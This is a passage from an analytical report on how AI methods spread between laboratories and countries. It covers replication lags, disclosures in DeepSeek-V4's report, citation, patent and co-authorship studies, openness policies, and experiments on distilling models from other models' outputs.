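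South Korea has a better claim. The internet company Naver announced its 204-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA in May 2021, a year after GPT-3, and Cottier does count it. According to VentureBeat, Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, was then waiting for technical details before he would call it truly comparable to GPT-3. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) described the model in technical detail that September, so outsiders could judge it 15 months after GPT-3 rather than 12.

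A loose comparison can also make a copy appear to have caught up. OpenAI announced DALL-E, which draws pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021. CogView, a Chinese counterpart that BAAI helped to build, followed in May. According to GovAI, a British research centre that surveyed 26 large Chinese models, the CogView team reported beating DALL-E, as did Baidu with a later model. Both teams had to machine-translate the captions to make the comparison, so their claims are weak evidence of parity. Still, a working Chinese version existed after about five months.

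### Two discoveries from DeepMind

DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, in March 2022. Cottier estimates that a developer who followed it could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. Buck reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the rule, but he gives no dates, so outsiders can't tell how long they had known it before DeepMind published.

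In 2022, Cottier reasoned from the public record that only DeepMind could have used the rule to build an equivalent of GPT-3 by that May, since other laboratories would have needed longer to train one. That was sensible at the time, but if Buck's account is right, OpenAI and Anthropic could have started well before DeepMind published the rule. Assuming that a rival learned of a method only when it was published makes the rival look slower than it was and hides the period of secrecy. DeepMind's publication ended the secrecy at once, because other laboratories could use a one-sentence rule without replicating the work.

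AlphaFold 2 was much harder to copy. DeepMind, in London, presented the system's predictions of protein shapes in November 2020 and published its paper on 15 July 2021. The same day, a team at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, a near-copy that had taken seven months. Before DeepMind's paper came out, the American team knew that the system learned to predict shapes directly from sets of related protein sequences, that it used attention, and that one component handled rotations in space consistently, but they did not know its exact architecture, loss function or training tricks.

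Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2, so its lower accuracy may be due partly to less compute and partly to missing details about AlphaFold 2's method.

### Methods that travelled from China

Western laboratories adopt methods that Chinese ones publish, and the clearest example is GRPO, which was published in February 2024. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, still used PPO for the Tülu 3 models it released that November. Ai2 released an updated version trained with GRPO in February 2025, about three weeks after R1 came out. Mistral followed in June with Magistral, for which it modified the algorithm. Ai2 took a year to adopt GRPO, but nearly all of that year passed before R1 showed what the algorithm could do in a very large model.

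Multi-head latent attention (MLA) took longer to spread than GRPO. While writing text, a model stores data on every earlier word, and in a long conversation this data fills the chip's memory. MLA compresses the data, which makes the model cheaper to run. DeepSeek introduced it with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, and Mistral adopted it 19 months later in Mistral Large 3, in December 2025. MLA probably took longer because it is part of a model's basic design, so adopting it normally means waiting for the next main training run, whereas a laboratory can apply GRPO to a model it already has.

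DeepSeek has also adopted methods from elsewhere. In April 2024, Meta researchers published multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead, and DeepSeek-V3 used a version of it that December.

The table compares these cases. The replication column gives the time to an early, well-dated version abroad, which may not be the first.

| Method | First known success | Outsiders learned | Version abroad | Concealment | Replication |
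|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's scale | About January 2020 or earlier | May 2020 | Gopher, UK, December 2020 | At least 4 months | 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Unknown | November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, US, July 2021 | Unknown | 7 months, not quite equal |
| DALL-E | Unknown | January 2021 | CogView, China, May 2021 | Unknown | 5 months |
| Chinchilla rule | Unknown; OpenAI and Anthropic had it before DeepMind published | March 2022 | None needed | Unknown | None |
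| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | November 2023 or earlier | September 2024 | DeepSeek, China, November 2024 (preview) and January 2025 (R1) | At least 10 months | 2 to 4 months |
| GRPO | Unknown | February 2024 | Ai2, US, February 2025 | Unknown | 12 months |
| MLA | Unknown | May 2024 | Mistral, France, December 2025 | Unknown | 19 months |

The two longest delays are for the Chinese methods, but this is not evidence that methods move more slowly from China to the West than the other way, because Western copying is harder to see. The leading Chinese models are nearly all open. In the West, Ai2 and Mistral say publicly how they train their open-weight models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly do not, and any of these three could have adopted MLA within months without outsiders noticing.

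### Knowing that something works

Most of the replication periods are short even though the copiers did not have the details of the original method. One explanation is what Epoch AI calls the "four minute mile" effect, in which laboratories put serious effort into doing something once they know that another laboratory has done it.

DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model made no progress with reinforcement learning. A team with no reason to believe in the method could reasonably have stopped there, but after o1 the same result would suggest a problem with the set-up. DeepSeek does not say when it ran the test or why it continued, so o1's influence on that decision is unknown.

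Cottier found the effect most clearly at Google and DeepMind. Before GPT-3, both had the engineers, data and chips to build such a model, but he thinks they lacked the insight that scaling up language models would be so useful and so predictable. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, anyone else would have taken another six months to match GPT-3's capabilities or discover the scaling laws behind it. His 90% range is one to 18 months, which is too wide to settle how much the news mattered. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told him that colleagues had already begun scaling up language models soon after October 2019, and that GPT-3 gave the effort an organisational push.

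GRPO is a small test of the same idea. The algorithm had been public for a year, yet Ai2 switched to it only after R1's success. But DeepSeek had also published R1's training settings, so copying GRPO had become easier as well as more attractive.

Knowing that something is possible helps a laboratory most when it already has the other resources needed to reproduce it. EleutherAI knew that GPT-3 worked, and how, but could not afford to match it. The quick copies of o1 are therefore better evidence of how fast well-funded Chinese companies can reproduce a method than of how fast methods spread between countries in general.

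Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. If so, the method stayed secret partly because competitors had not investigated it, and an accurate rumour could have revealed it sooner.

### The methods missing from the sample

The table above can include only methods that someone has released, leaked or rediscovered. It omits methods that are still secret, which will tend to be the ones that laboratories hide longest.

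The effect on an average can be large. Suppose laboratories invent one method a month for two years, and hide them alternately for six months and for three years. At the end of the two years, outsiders know of nine methods, all hidden for six months. They would put the average concealment period at six months, when the true average is 21. Waiting longer helps, since the methods hidden for three years eventually become known, but a list of recent methods will always over-represent those that became known quickly.

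The known dates give only minimum delays for a second reason. According to Buck, OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so any new method used in that run stayed inside the company for at least that long, plus the length of the run. Nobody has published a list of those methods, so no timeline includes them.

Replication periods are also biased toward short ones, because people study famous successes. The Transformer, GPT-3 and o1 attracted wide attention, which gave other laboratories strong reasons to copy them quickly. Years may pass before a second laboratory uses a method that cuts training costs by a tenth, if any ever does, and people rarely document how such methods spread.

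Better sampling cannot fully solve the problem, but indirect evidence puts some limit on how much remains hidden. Buck argues that companies cannot have very large algorithmic secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data. He concedes that the developers of open-weight models probably relied heavily on distillation, which would hide part of the difference in methods. The benchmark lag therefore cannot rule out a secret that doubles a company's effective compute. A secret that multiplied it a hundredfold would be much harder to hide in a released model, though a company could still keep that model for its own use.

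Negative results are the hardest knowledge to trace because they never appear in a product, so no release date shows when outsiders learned of them. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that simply doing more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not produce enormous gains. A rival who doesn't know such a result may use months of computing time to discover it.

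## What papers, patents and open weights reveal

Laboratories also disclose methods on purpose, in papers, patents and downloadable models. Some of the most detailed public accounts of how to build a large model now come from Chinese companies, so Western laboratories can learn as much from these sources as Chinese ones can.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash in April 2026. It published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, and described the models in a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, most of them in small networks called experts. Each layer has 384 experts, and a router picks six of them for each token (a word or part of a word), so the model uses only 49 billion parameters per token.

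The main new idea is a form of attention that needs less computation and memory, and DeepSeek describes it in enough detail for another team to rebuild it. Like MLA, it compresses the data that a model stores on earlier tokens, and most of V4's layers alternate between two ways of doing so. Half of these layers merge the data for every four tokens into one entry and read only the 1,024 most relevant entries, out of 250,000 for a million-token text. The other half merge the data for every 128 tokens and read all the entries, about 7,800 for the same text. DeepSeek calculates that at that length V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic that its predecessor V3.2 needs to write one token, and 10% of the memory for the stored data.

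DeepSeek is just as exact about training. After each batch of text, a procedure called an optimiser decides how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek used one called Muon for most of V4. An ordinary adjustment is strong in a few directions and feeble in the rest. Muon evens it out by pushing the strength s of each direction towards 1, through repeated use of

s → as + bs³ + cs⁵.

DeepSeek uses two sets of values for a, b and c, and a competitor can copy all six numbers in a minute. The first eight rounds use 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, which multiply a very small strength by about 3.4 each time. The last two rounds use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which bring the strengths close to 1. For example, a strength of 0.8 becomes 0.996 after the first of these rounds and 1.00001 after the second.

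The passage on training problems may be the most useful to a rival. The model's error sometimes jumped without warning during training, and going back to an earlier saved copy helped only until the next jump. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse, and found two remedies. The first is to choose the experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. This adds about 20% to the running time, so DeepSeek switches it on only after a jump. The second is to cap certain values inside each expert at 10, which takes very little code. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works.

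It credits the cap to a 2025 publication by OpenAI, which released its open-weight gpt-oss models that August. A technique that an American company had made public therefore helped a Chinese company train its largest model, and the Chinese company then reported publicly that the technique works at 1.6 trillion parameters.

Outsiders can also estimate how much compute the main training run took. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 10^25 operations, nearly three times that for DeepSeek-V3.

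### What it left out

The largest omission is detail about the training data. DeepSeek lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, and says that it favoured scientific papers and technical reports, but it gives no proportions. In its separate documentation for the model, DeepSeek (2026) divides the data for the main training run into public and licensed, again without amounts. It also says that its own researchers produce the question-and-answer pairs for later training, and that a small portion of these may be based on what users typed. It does not say how much of the public data was written by other companies' models.

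It is hard to tell which of the published methods matter. V4-Flash beat the larger V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests of the untuned models, and DeepSeek credits the combination of better architecture, data and training. A rival who copies the architecture but trains on worse data may get a disappointing model and not know why.

DeepSeek's account of the training settings also omits the number of chips and the length of the run, but it describes the software in more detail. DeepSeek wrote a program that lets the chips compute and exchange data at the same time, tested it on chips from Nvidia and Huawei, and measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times on general workloads. It released only the Nvidia version of the code.

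DeepSeek's report includes some failures, such as repeated returns to earlier copies of the model and an older way of connecting layers that often made training unstable. But companies describe the failures that lead up to a success, and outsiders can't tell how many ideas DeepSeek tried and dropped.

### What the weights add

Engineers who download the weights don't have to trust DeepSeek's description of the model. They can check the design, switch parts of it off, train the model further, and run tests that the developer never saw, as the US government's testers did with V4. But the weights reveal very little about how DeepSeek trained the model. They don't show the order of the training stages, the learning rate or the data, apart from scraps of text that the model has memorised.

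Weights therefore spread capability faster than they spread methods. A company that builds on someone else's model doesn't have to spend time replicating it, but also doesn't learn how to make such a model. For example, Cursor, an American start-up that sells a coding assistant, acknowledged in 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model partly from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (Thorbecke, *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*).

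Many developers build on Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* gives figures from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, derived from Chinese models. Over the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads from the site and American developers for 15.8%. Downloads are a weak measure because one engineer's script can fetch the same file many times. Fine-tuned models are better evidence because someone has done at least some work on each one.

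When American companies release a closed model, they usually publish a system card that mostly covers what the model can do and how they tested its safety. They reveal much less about how they made the model. OpenAI set the pattern in March 2023, when it declined to give GPT-4's size, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. Its 2024 announcement of the reasoning model o1 was more informative than most. The table compares that announcement with DeepSeek's disclosures.

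| | *DeepSeek-V4*, the report | V4's weights | OpenAI's o1 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and size | Full description | An exact copy | Withheld |
| Training method | Optimiser, schedule and settings | Hardly recoverable | Reinforcement learning, without the algorithm or the reward |
| Training compute | Outsiders can estimate it | Parameter count only | Withheld |
| Training data | Total and categories | Memorised fragments at most | Withheld |
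| The model's reasoning | Described | Visible in full | Summaries and a few complete examples |

Rivals' gains from the two documents differed less than the lengths of these lists suggest. Several rivals had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's short announcement. DeepSeek's long report mostly saves time for laboratories that already know how to train large models, and Cottier's finding on GPT-3 suggests that knowing the exact settings saves only a modest amount.

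### What a citation records

Papers and patents list the earlier work they draw on, so researchers can follow ideas across borders by counting citations. For example, Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States introduced the Muon optimizer in 2024, and Moonshot, in Beijing, published a version for large models in 2025. DeepSeek cites both and explains which of Moonshot's changes it adopted. It kept a penalty on large parameters, for instance, but left out a cap on attention values because the design of its V4 model made the cap unnecessary. Outsiders can therefore tell where the method came from and that DeepSeek had it working by April 2026.

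DeepSeek's citation of Muon doesn't show when the company first used it. DeepSeek may have adopted Muon a year earlier, since the citation became public only with the finished model. A laboratory that uses a method but publishes nothing leaves no citations to count, and an author may cite a paper out of courtesy or only to criticise it. Citation counts measure how much published work in one country refers to published work in another, but not how long a method took to spread between them.

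### Methods named in papers, 2005 to 2019

Yao, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining*, tried to measure the use of methods more directly. They collected 122,446 papers from the journals and conferences that the China Computer Federation ranks for AI, and trained a model to pick out the names of methods in the methodology and experiment sections, so a passing mention in an introduction did not count. For each method, they treated the paper most often cited beside its name as the original source. This gave them 5,118 methods, and hand checks of 800 found that the source was correct in 92.5% to 98% of cases.

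The flow of methods from country A to country B is then a weighted count:

flow = (papers in B that cite A's methods in their experiments) + ½ × (papers in B that cite them in their methodology).

If American researchers test a Chinese method in ten papers and describe it in the methodology of four others, the flow from China to the United States goes up by 12.

Between 2005 and 2009, most of the flow of methods between countries came from the United States, France and the United Kingdom, and little came from China. By 2015 to 2019, the flow from China to the United States was the fourth largest between any two countries, and France had dropped out of the top ten. Chinese methods were reaching American researchers in large numbers years before DeepSeek became famous.

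Some of that growth reflects the growing number of papers. The count does not adjust for how much each country publishes, so if every country published twice as many papers and cited as before, every flow would double. When Yao and colleagues divided each country's number of widely used methods by its number of papers, the United States came first among the ten countries with the most methods, and China fell behind Singapore, Israel and Switzerland.

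Two other results from the study bear more directly on timing. Datasets took at least two years to become widely used. The image collection COCO, for example, was introduced in 2014 and was common by 2016. Later methods also spread to more datasets in their first two years than earlier ones did, which the team attributes partly to easier access to papers online. But years are too coarse a unit for measuring lags of a few months, and the years given are not always right. The team dates the Transformer to 2018, although Google researchers published it in 2017.

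### American and Chinese patents

Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, had to identify AI patents themselves because neither country's patent office labels them. The US office had built a program to do this, but they estimate that only 40.5% of the patents it flagged were about AI and that it missed more than 60% of AI patents. They trained a language model on the same hand-labelled examples. Of the patents this model flagged, 97% were about AI, and it found 91% of all AI patents. They then applied it to 7.7 million American patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and 5.4 million Chinese patents granted from 2010.

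In 2023 China granted 183,302 AI patents and the United States 48,197. These counts are weak evidence of who leads, because China grants more patents of every kind. AI patents made up almost the same share of all patents in both countries, 20.5% in China and 21.2% in the United States.

For the direction of learning, the team used an index of how readily Chinese patents cite American ones:

p = (citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents).

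Suppose there are 1,000 American patents and 4,000 Chinese ones, and this year's Chinese patents cite the American ones 30 times and the Chinese ones 60 times. Then p = (30 / 1,000) / (60 / 4,000) = 2, so this year's Chinese patents are twice as likely to cite any given American patent as any given Chinese one. A value of 1 would mean no preference. The team also calculates the reverse index, for American patents that cite Chinese ones.

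Both indices have risen since about 2005, with no sign that American and Chinese inventors are drawing apart in AI. Chinese AI patents are more likely than other Chinese patents to cite American work, while American AI patents are less likely than other American patents to cite Chinese work. This difference is largest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware.

SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary by a Stanford research centre on the Chinese economy, puts the result more simply: Chinese AI inventors cite American patents far more intensively than the reverse. That comparison between the two countries is the weaker part of the evidence. The index is the same as

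p = (citations to US patents ÷ citations to Chinese patents) × (number of Chinese patents ÷ number of US patents).

China's stock of patents has grown very quickly. If many of the new patents are minor and nobody cites them, the last factor rises, which raises p without any change in what Chinese inventors read. The same growth lowers the index for American inventors. Comparing AI patents with other patents from the same country avoids this problem, because both use the same stocks. The data therefore give good support to the claim that Chinese inventors rely on American work more in AI than in other fields, but weaker support to any claim about how much more they rely on American work than Americans rely on Chinese work.

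The study sorts patents largely by the office that granted them, so it can count foreign companies' patents as American. The leading holders of US AI patents include Samsung, Canon and Sony. Some of what looks like Chinese reliance on the United States is probably reliance on South Korean and Japanese companies that file there.

Patents are a poor guide to the methods behind recent language models. The patent data end in 2023, and patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, by which time rivals have often copied the product. Companies that want to keep a training method secret also have good reason not to patent it, since a patent requires them to describe it. IBM and Microsoft lead the American list in nearly every subfield, while Anthropic and OpenAI, whose methods other laboratories most want to copy, are not among the companies the team highlights.

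### Joint papers

Co-authors share methods before publication, along with tacit knowledge that papers leave out. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) covers 5.4 million AI papers and about 363,000 AI scientists from 2000 to 2021. It assigns each paper to the country of its last author, usually the head of the laboratory. The United States produced 25% of the papers and China 18%. American papers averaged 5.4 citations in their first two years, and Chinese papers averaged 2.3.

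Joint papers between the two countries have become more common since 2000 but are still rare. They have more impact than similar papers that either country writes without the other. Better-known scientists may find it easier to work abroad, so the partnership may not be the cause.

A small group of scientists who have moved between the United States and China does much of this joint work. The study compared scientists who had moved from the United States to China with scientists in China who had not, matching them on experience, output and citations. The movers had American co-authors on 54% of their later papers, and the others on 3%. Among scientists in the United States, those who had come from China had Chinese co-authors on 42% of their papers, and the rest on 1.5%.

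For these people and their close colleagues, there is almost no delay between the two countries. But they are a poor sample of the people who build frontier models, because the study covers anyone with at least three papers, most of them on AI, and such people work mainly in universities. The study also ends a year before ChatGPT's release, when the leading companies still published much more. Co-authorship is therefore good evidence of how academic ideas spread, but weak evidence of how today's commercial methods do.

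### Which way openness is moving

American companies now publish less about their research. The GPT-4 technical report, released in 2023, omitted the model's architecture and training method. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying generative AI papers by six months if it judged them strategically important.

Such a rule extends the concealment period by at most six months, and only for methods that rivals have not already found. If DeepMind had held back its Chinchilla rule for six months, OpenAI and Anthropic would have lost nothing, because according to Buck they already knew it. Laboratories that did not know it, in China and elsewhere, would have continued to train models that were too large for their training data. A publication delay therefore tends to protect the leading laboratories as a group more than it protects them from each other.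 The delay would not show up directly in benchmark lags.

Secrecy also makes citation counts less reliable. If American companies publish fewer methods, Chinese papers will cite fewer of them, and readers could mistake that drop for a decline in what China learns from the United States.

Chinese developers release some models openly and keep others closed. In the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba was offering Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its own cloud service, and that Z.ai (Zhipu) was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed. ByteDance and Kuaishou already kept their best video models closed. Chinese developers cannot raise as much money as American ones, so they need revenue and have less reason to give away their best models. Investors from the Gulf, for example, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with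 some $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

Thorbecke, a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, argued at about the same time that the retreat would not go far. Open models brought Chinese companies customers, prestige and recruits, and weakened American companies' hold on the market. Competition had also pushed Baidu toward openness. Its chief executive had long argued for closed models, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

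Later events have so far fit her view better. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, and in July 2026 Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model up to then. But ChinaTalk's point about money still applies, and a developer that is spending more on each new model may yet decide it cannot afford to give the next one away.

If Chinese companies do close their best models, the first to fall behind will be those who build on them, including the Singapore government, university laboratories in poorer countries, and American start-ups such as Cursor. Leading American laboratories would lose the chance to study Chinese designs such as V4's attention mechanism, so their lag behind Chinese methods would grow. The effect on China's own lag is harder to predict. Chinese companies would no longer learn from one another's reports, as DeepSeek did from Moonshot's work on Muon, but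 they would have more money for chips from paying customers.

### What governments restrict

Governments have so far done more to discourage cooperation than to forbid publication. In 2018 the US Department of Justice started its China Initiative to counter threats including technology theft, and the National Institutes of Health investigated hundreds of scientists, most of them over resources received from China. AlShebli and colleagues cite research that found a marked drop in joint American and Chinese work in the life sciences afterwards. Scientists told the researchers that they had become reluctant to start or continue such projects. In 2020 the Chinese science ministry changed how it evaluates researchers to encourage them to publish in domestic journals. Both countries' policies slow the spread of knowledge between colleagues, but neither stops anyone from reading a public paper.

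In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required export licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted models whose weights were already public, so it would not have covered releases like V4. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, just before most of it was due to apply.

The Chinese government has encouraged openness. Its five-year plan of March 2026 calls for promoting open-source systems, and party newspapers have begun to use "open source" as a metaphor for China's approach to development. ChinaTalk points out that funding for open models has not followed, and doubts that Beijing would pay the billions needed to keep them open.

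In a summary of their patent study, Fang and colleagues warn that limits on collaboration and on the movement of researchers may slow both the spread of AI methods and the pace of invention. They expect China to suffer more, because its AI patents draw more on American ones. The direction of these effects is plausible, but the study's data cover citations between published patents, not what happens when a government cuts off a source. When its access to chips was limited, DeepSeek looked for methods that need fewer of them, then published many of those it found.

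## Experiments on learning from another model's outputs

Developers that keep their weights and methods private still have to show customers the answers their models write. Distillation uses those answers to train another model. The experimental evidence is better for distillation than for the other channels because researchers can test it under controlled conditions, with a known *teacher* (the model that supplies the outputs) and *student* (the model that learns from them).

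### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Strict distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, trains the student on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives 90% to Canberra, 9% to Sydney and 1% to Melbourne. If pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's, training adjusts the student to reduce

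Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Developers often flatten the teacher's probabilities first, by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 100%. With T = 2, the three cities get 70%, 22% and 7%, so the student learns more from the fact that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne.

In the looser kind of distillation, the student sees only the word "Canberra", and training makes that word more likely. If the teacher completed the sentence thousands of times, about 9% of the completions would be "Sydney", and the student would move towards the same probabilities. Text can therefore teach the student those probabilities, but it takes many more examples.

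Companies that distil a rival's closed model have to use text. Nathan Lambert, who helped build Ai2's Olmo 3 models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the interfaces customers use to query closed models do not provide the information that strict distillation needs. The two models may also need the same vocabulary. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) compared the teacher's and student's vocabularies token by token before training and excluded every pair that did not match exactly. Strict distillation is therefore easiest with an open-weight teacher from the same family. Since most leading open-weight models are Chinese, a Chinese laboratory can use it on a domestic rival's model but not on the best American ones.

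Closed reasoning models also hide much of their text, which makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. *ReAD* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access: the final answer alone, the reasoning with the answer, and the token probabilities. A customer of a closed reasoning model usually gets little more than the final answer. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, as a teacher. Its answers averaged 247 tokens, compared with about 4,000 for the two other teachers. Students trained to reproduce such short answers could start writing short answers themselves, and their performance sometimes collapsed. The team avoided this by showing Luna's answer to a copy of the student and using that copy's probabilities to correct the student's own attempts.

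No level of access to a teacher model reveals how it was trained. R1's answers, for example, don't reveal that DeepSeek used GRPO. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) examined what a student model does learn from its teacher, using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. After training, the student was more likely to write the kinds of sentence that the researchers had traced to the teacher. Training on science examples also improved its mathematics, which the researchers tentatively attribute to similar teacher sentences in both subjects. If they are right, the student was learning general habits of reasoning.

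### DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher

DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment, using its own model's outputs. It fine-tuned small open models, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Mathematics and code made up 92% of the tokens. The reasoning examples came from an intermediate version of R1, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. It trained the small models on the full set two or three times and did not use reinforcement learning on them.

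The table gives their scores in per cent. AIME is the 2024 contest, MATH is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions with four options each.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
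| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Intermediate R1 (the teacher) | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Small models retained mathematical skill much better than scientific knowledge. The smallest student scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with GPT-4o's 9.3%, but on GPQA it scored only nine points above random guessing, while GPT-4o got 49.9%. Students of different sizes are not strictly comparable, because the two smallest started from a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. The starting model also matters among larger students, as a 70-billion-parameter student based on Meta's Llama did slightly worse on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter student based on Qwen.

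The fifth row shows how much the teacher added. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without a teacher, and it scored 25 points below the distilled version on AIME. But the much larger R1-Zero, also trained without a teacher, came within two points of the finished R1. In DeepSeek's results, a teacher helps a small model a lot, while a very large model can get most of the way in mathematics without one.

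Epoch AI classes the R1 experiment as distillation in the strict sense, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. The results are therefore a fair guide to what a rival could do with text from a closed model, except that DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning.

Other teams could also train student models on R1's outputs because its weights and reasoning were public, but doing it well took skill. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these attempts, lists a 32-billion-parameter model called Light-R1 that scored 73.0% on AIME, matching DeepSeek's own student. A 7-billion-parameter model from another project, Synthetic-1, scored only 30.0%, against 55.5% for DeepSeek's student of that size.

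### Why the strongest teacher is not always the best

Several experiments have varied the teacher model, and in most of them small student models did not learn best from the strongest teacher available. This is evidence against American frontier models being uniquely valuable as teachers for small students.

*OpenThoughts* (2025) trained the same student on answers from different models. The student scored 1.9 points higher on code and 2.6 higher on mathematics when it learned from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than when it learned from R1, although R1 itself beats QwQ-32B by eight points on GPQA and 23 on a set of engineering entrance questions. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that neither a teacher's size nor its scores reliably predicted how much the student improved. R1 did little for a 3-billion-parameter student.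 Qwen students often improved less with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which come from a different family, than with Chinese teachers, and the team suspects that unfamiliar patterns of reasoning are harder to learn. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) found a similar result in physics, where a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model taught a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student better than gpt-oss-120b or a larger Qwen model did.

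*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) is the main counterexample. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the stronger teacher consistently produced students at least as good as the weaker teacher's. This was partly because the stronger teacher solved more problems and so supplied more correct examples, on some puzzles 1.3 to 1.8 times as many. When the researchers kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, the advantage shrank substantially. A company that pays for every answer would still benefit from a stronger teacher, because it would waste less money on wrong answers.

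Imitation also transfers some skills poorly. *Muted Distillation* (2026) tested a 397-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student on office tasks that take many steps. On one set, the teacher used about 8,600 tokens per task. A student trained on records of the teacher's work used 24,800, more than it had used before training. The student did not learn the teacher's efficiency, perhaps because a weak model that copies a strong one's moves still has to recover from its own mistakes. This matters because the accused Chinese companies allegedly wanted long, multi-step work from Claude.

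The students in these comparisons are small, mostly between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A model that large may learn patterns that a small one cannot, so the finding that a mid-sized domestic teacher is good enough may not hold for the companies closest to the frontier.

### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves compute severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Its April 2026 essay starts from the R1 experiment and estimates how much compute an ordinary model would need in its main training run to match the distilled Qwen models. The estimated saving is severalfold on GPQA. On MATH it is a factor of hundreds or more, which the author takes as a warning that single benchmarks mislead.

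He therefore looked for savings that hold across many kinds of task. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods Ai2 used to build it, so distillation cut the training data by at most a factor of six in that case. His other example is OpenAI's small models, such as GPT-5-mini and its predecessors. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. These savings in data and parameters don't convert neatly into savings in compute.

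The essay gives several reasons for caution. Student models lose skill as they get smaller, and the author would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the teacher's full range. Popular benchmarks may overstate the general ability of distilled models. Leading companies could reserve their strongest models for themselves or chosen customers. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to need large-scale reinforcement learning, which each laboratory has to run for itself.

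*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied the trade-off more systematically, for distillation in the strict sense. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain compute budget, which grows with the size of the student, and ordinary training is better above it. If a developer would have to train the teacher as well, for the sake of a single student, ordinary training is the better choice. Followers benefit because someone else has already trained the teacher, but the result suggests that a follower with enough chips would lose this advantage.

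If the effective compute behind the best models grows tenfold a year, as roughly assumed earlier for the Chinese lag, a threefold saving is worth about six months and a fivefold saving about eight. Eight months is longer than the whole Chinese lag of four to six months in 2026.

### The dispute over Chinese progress

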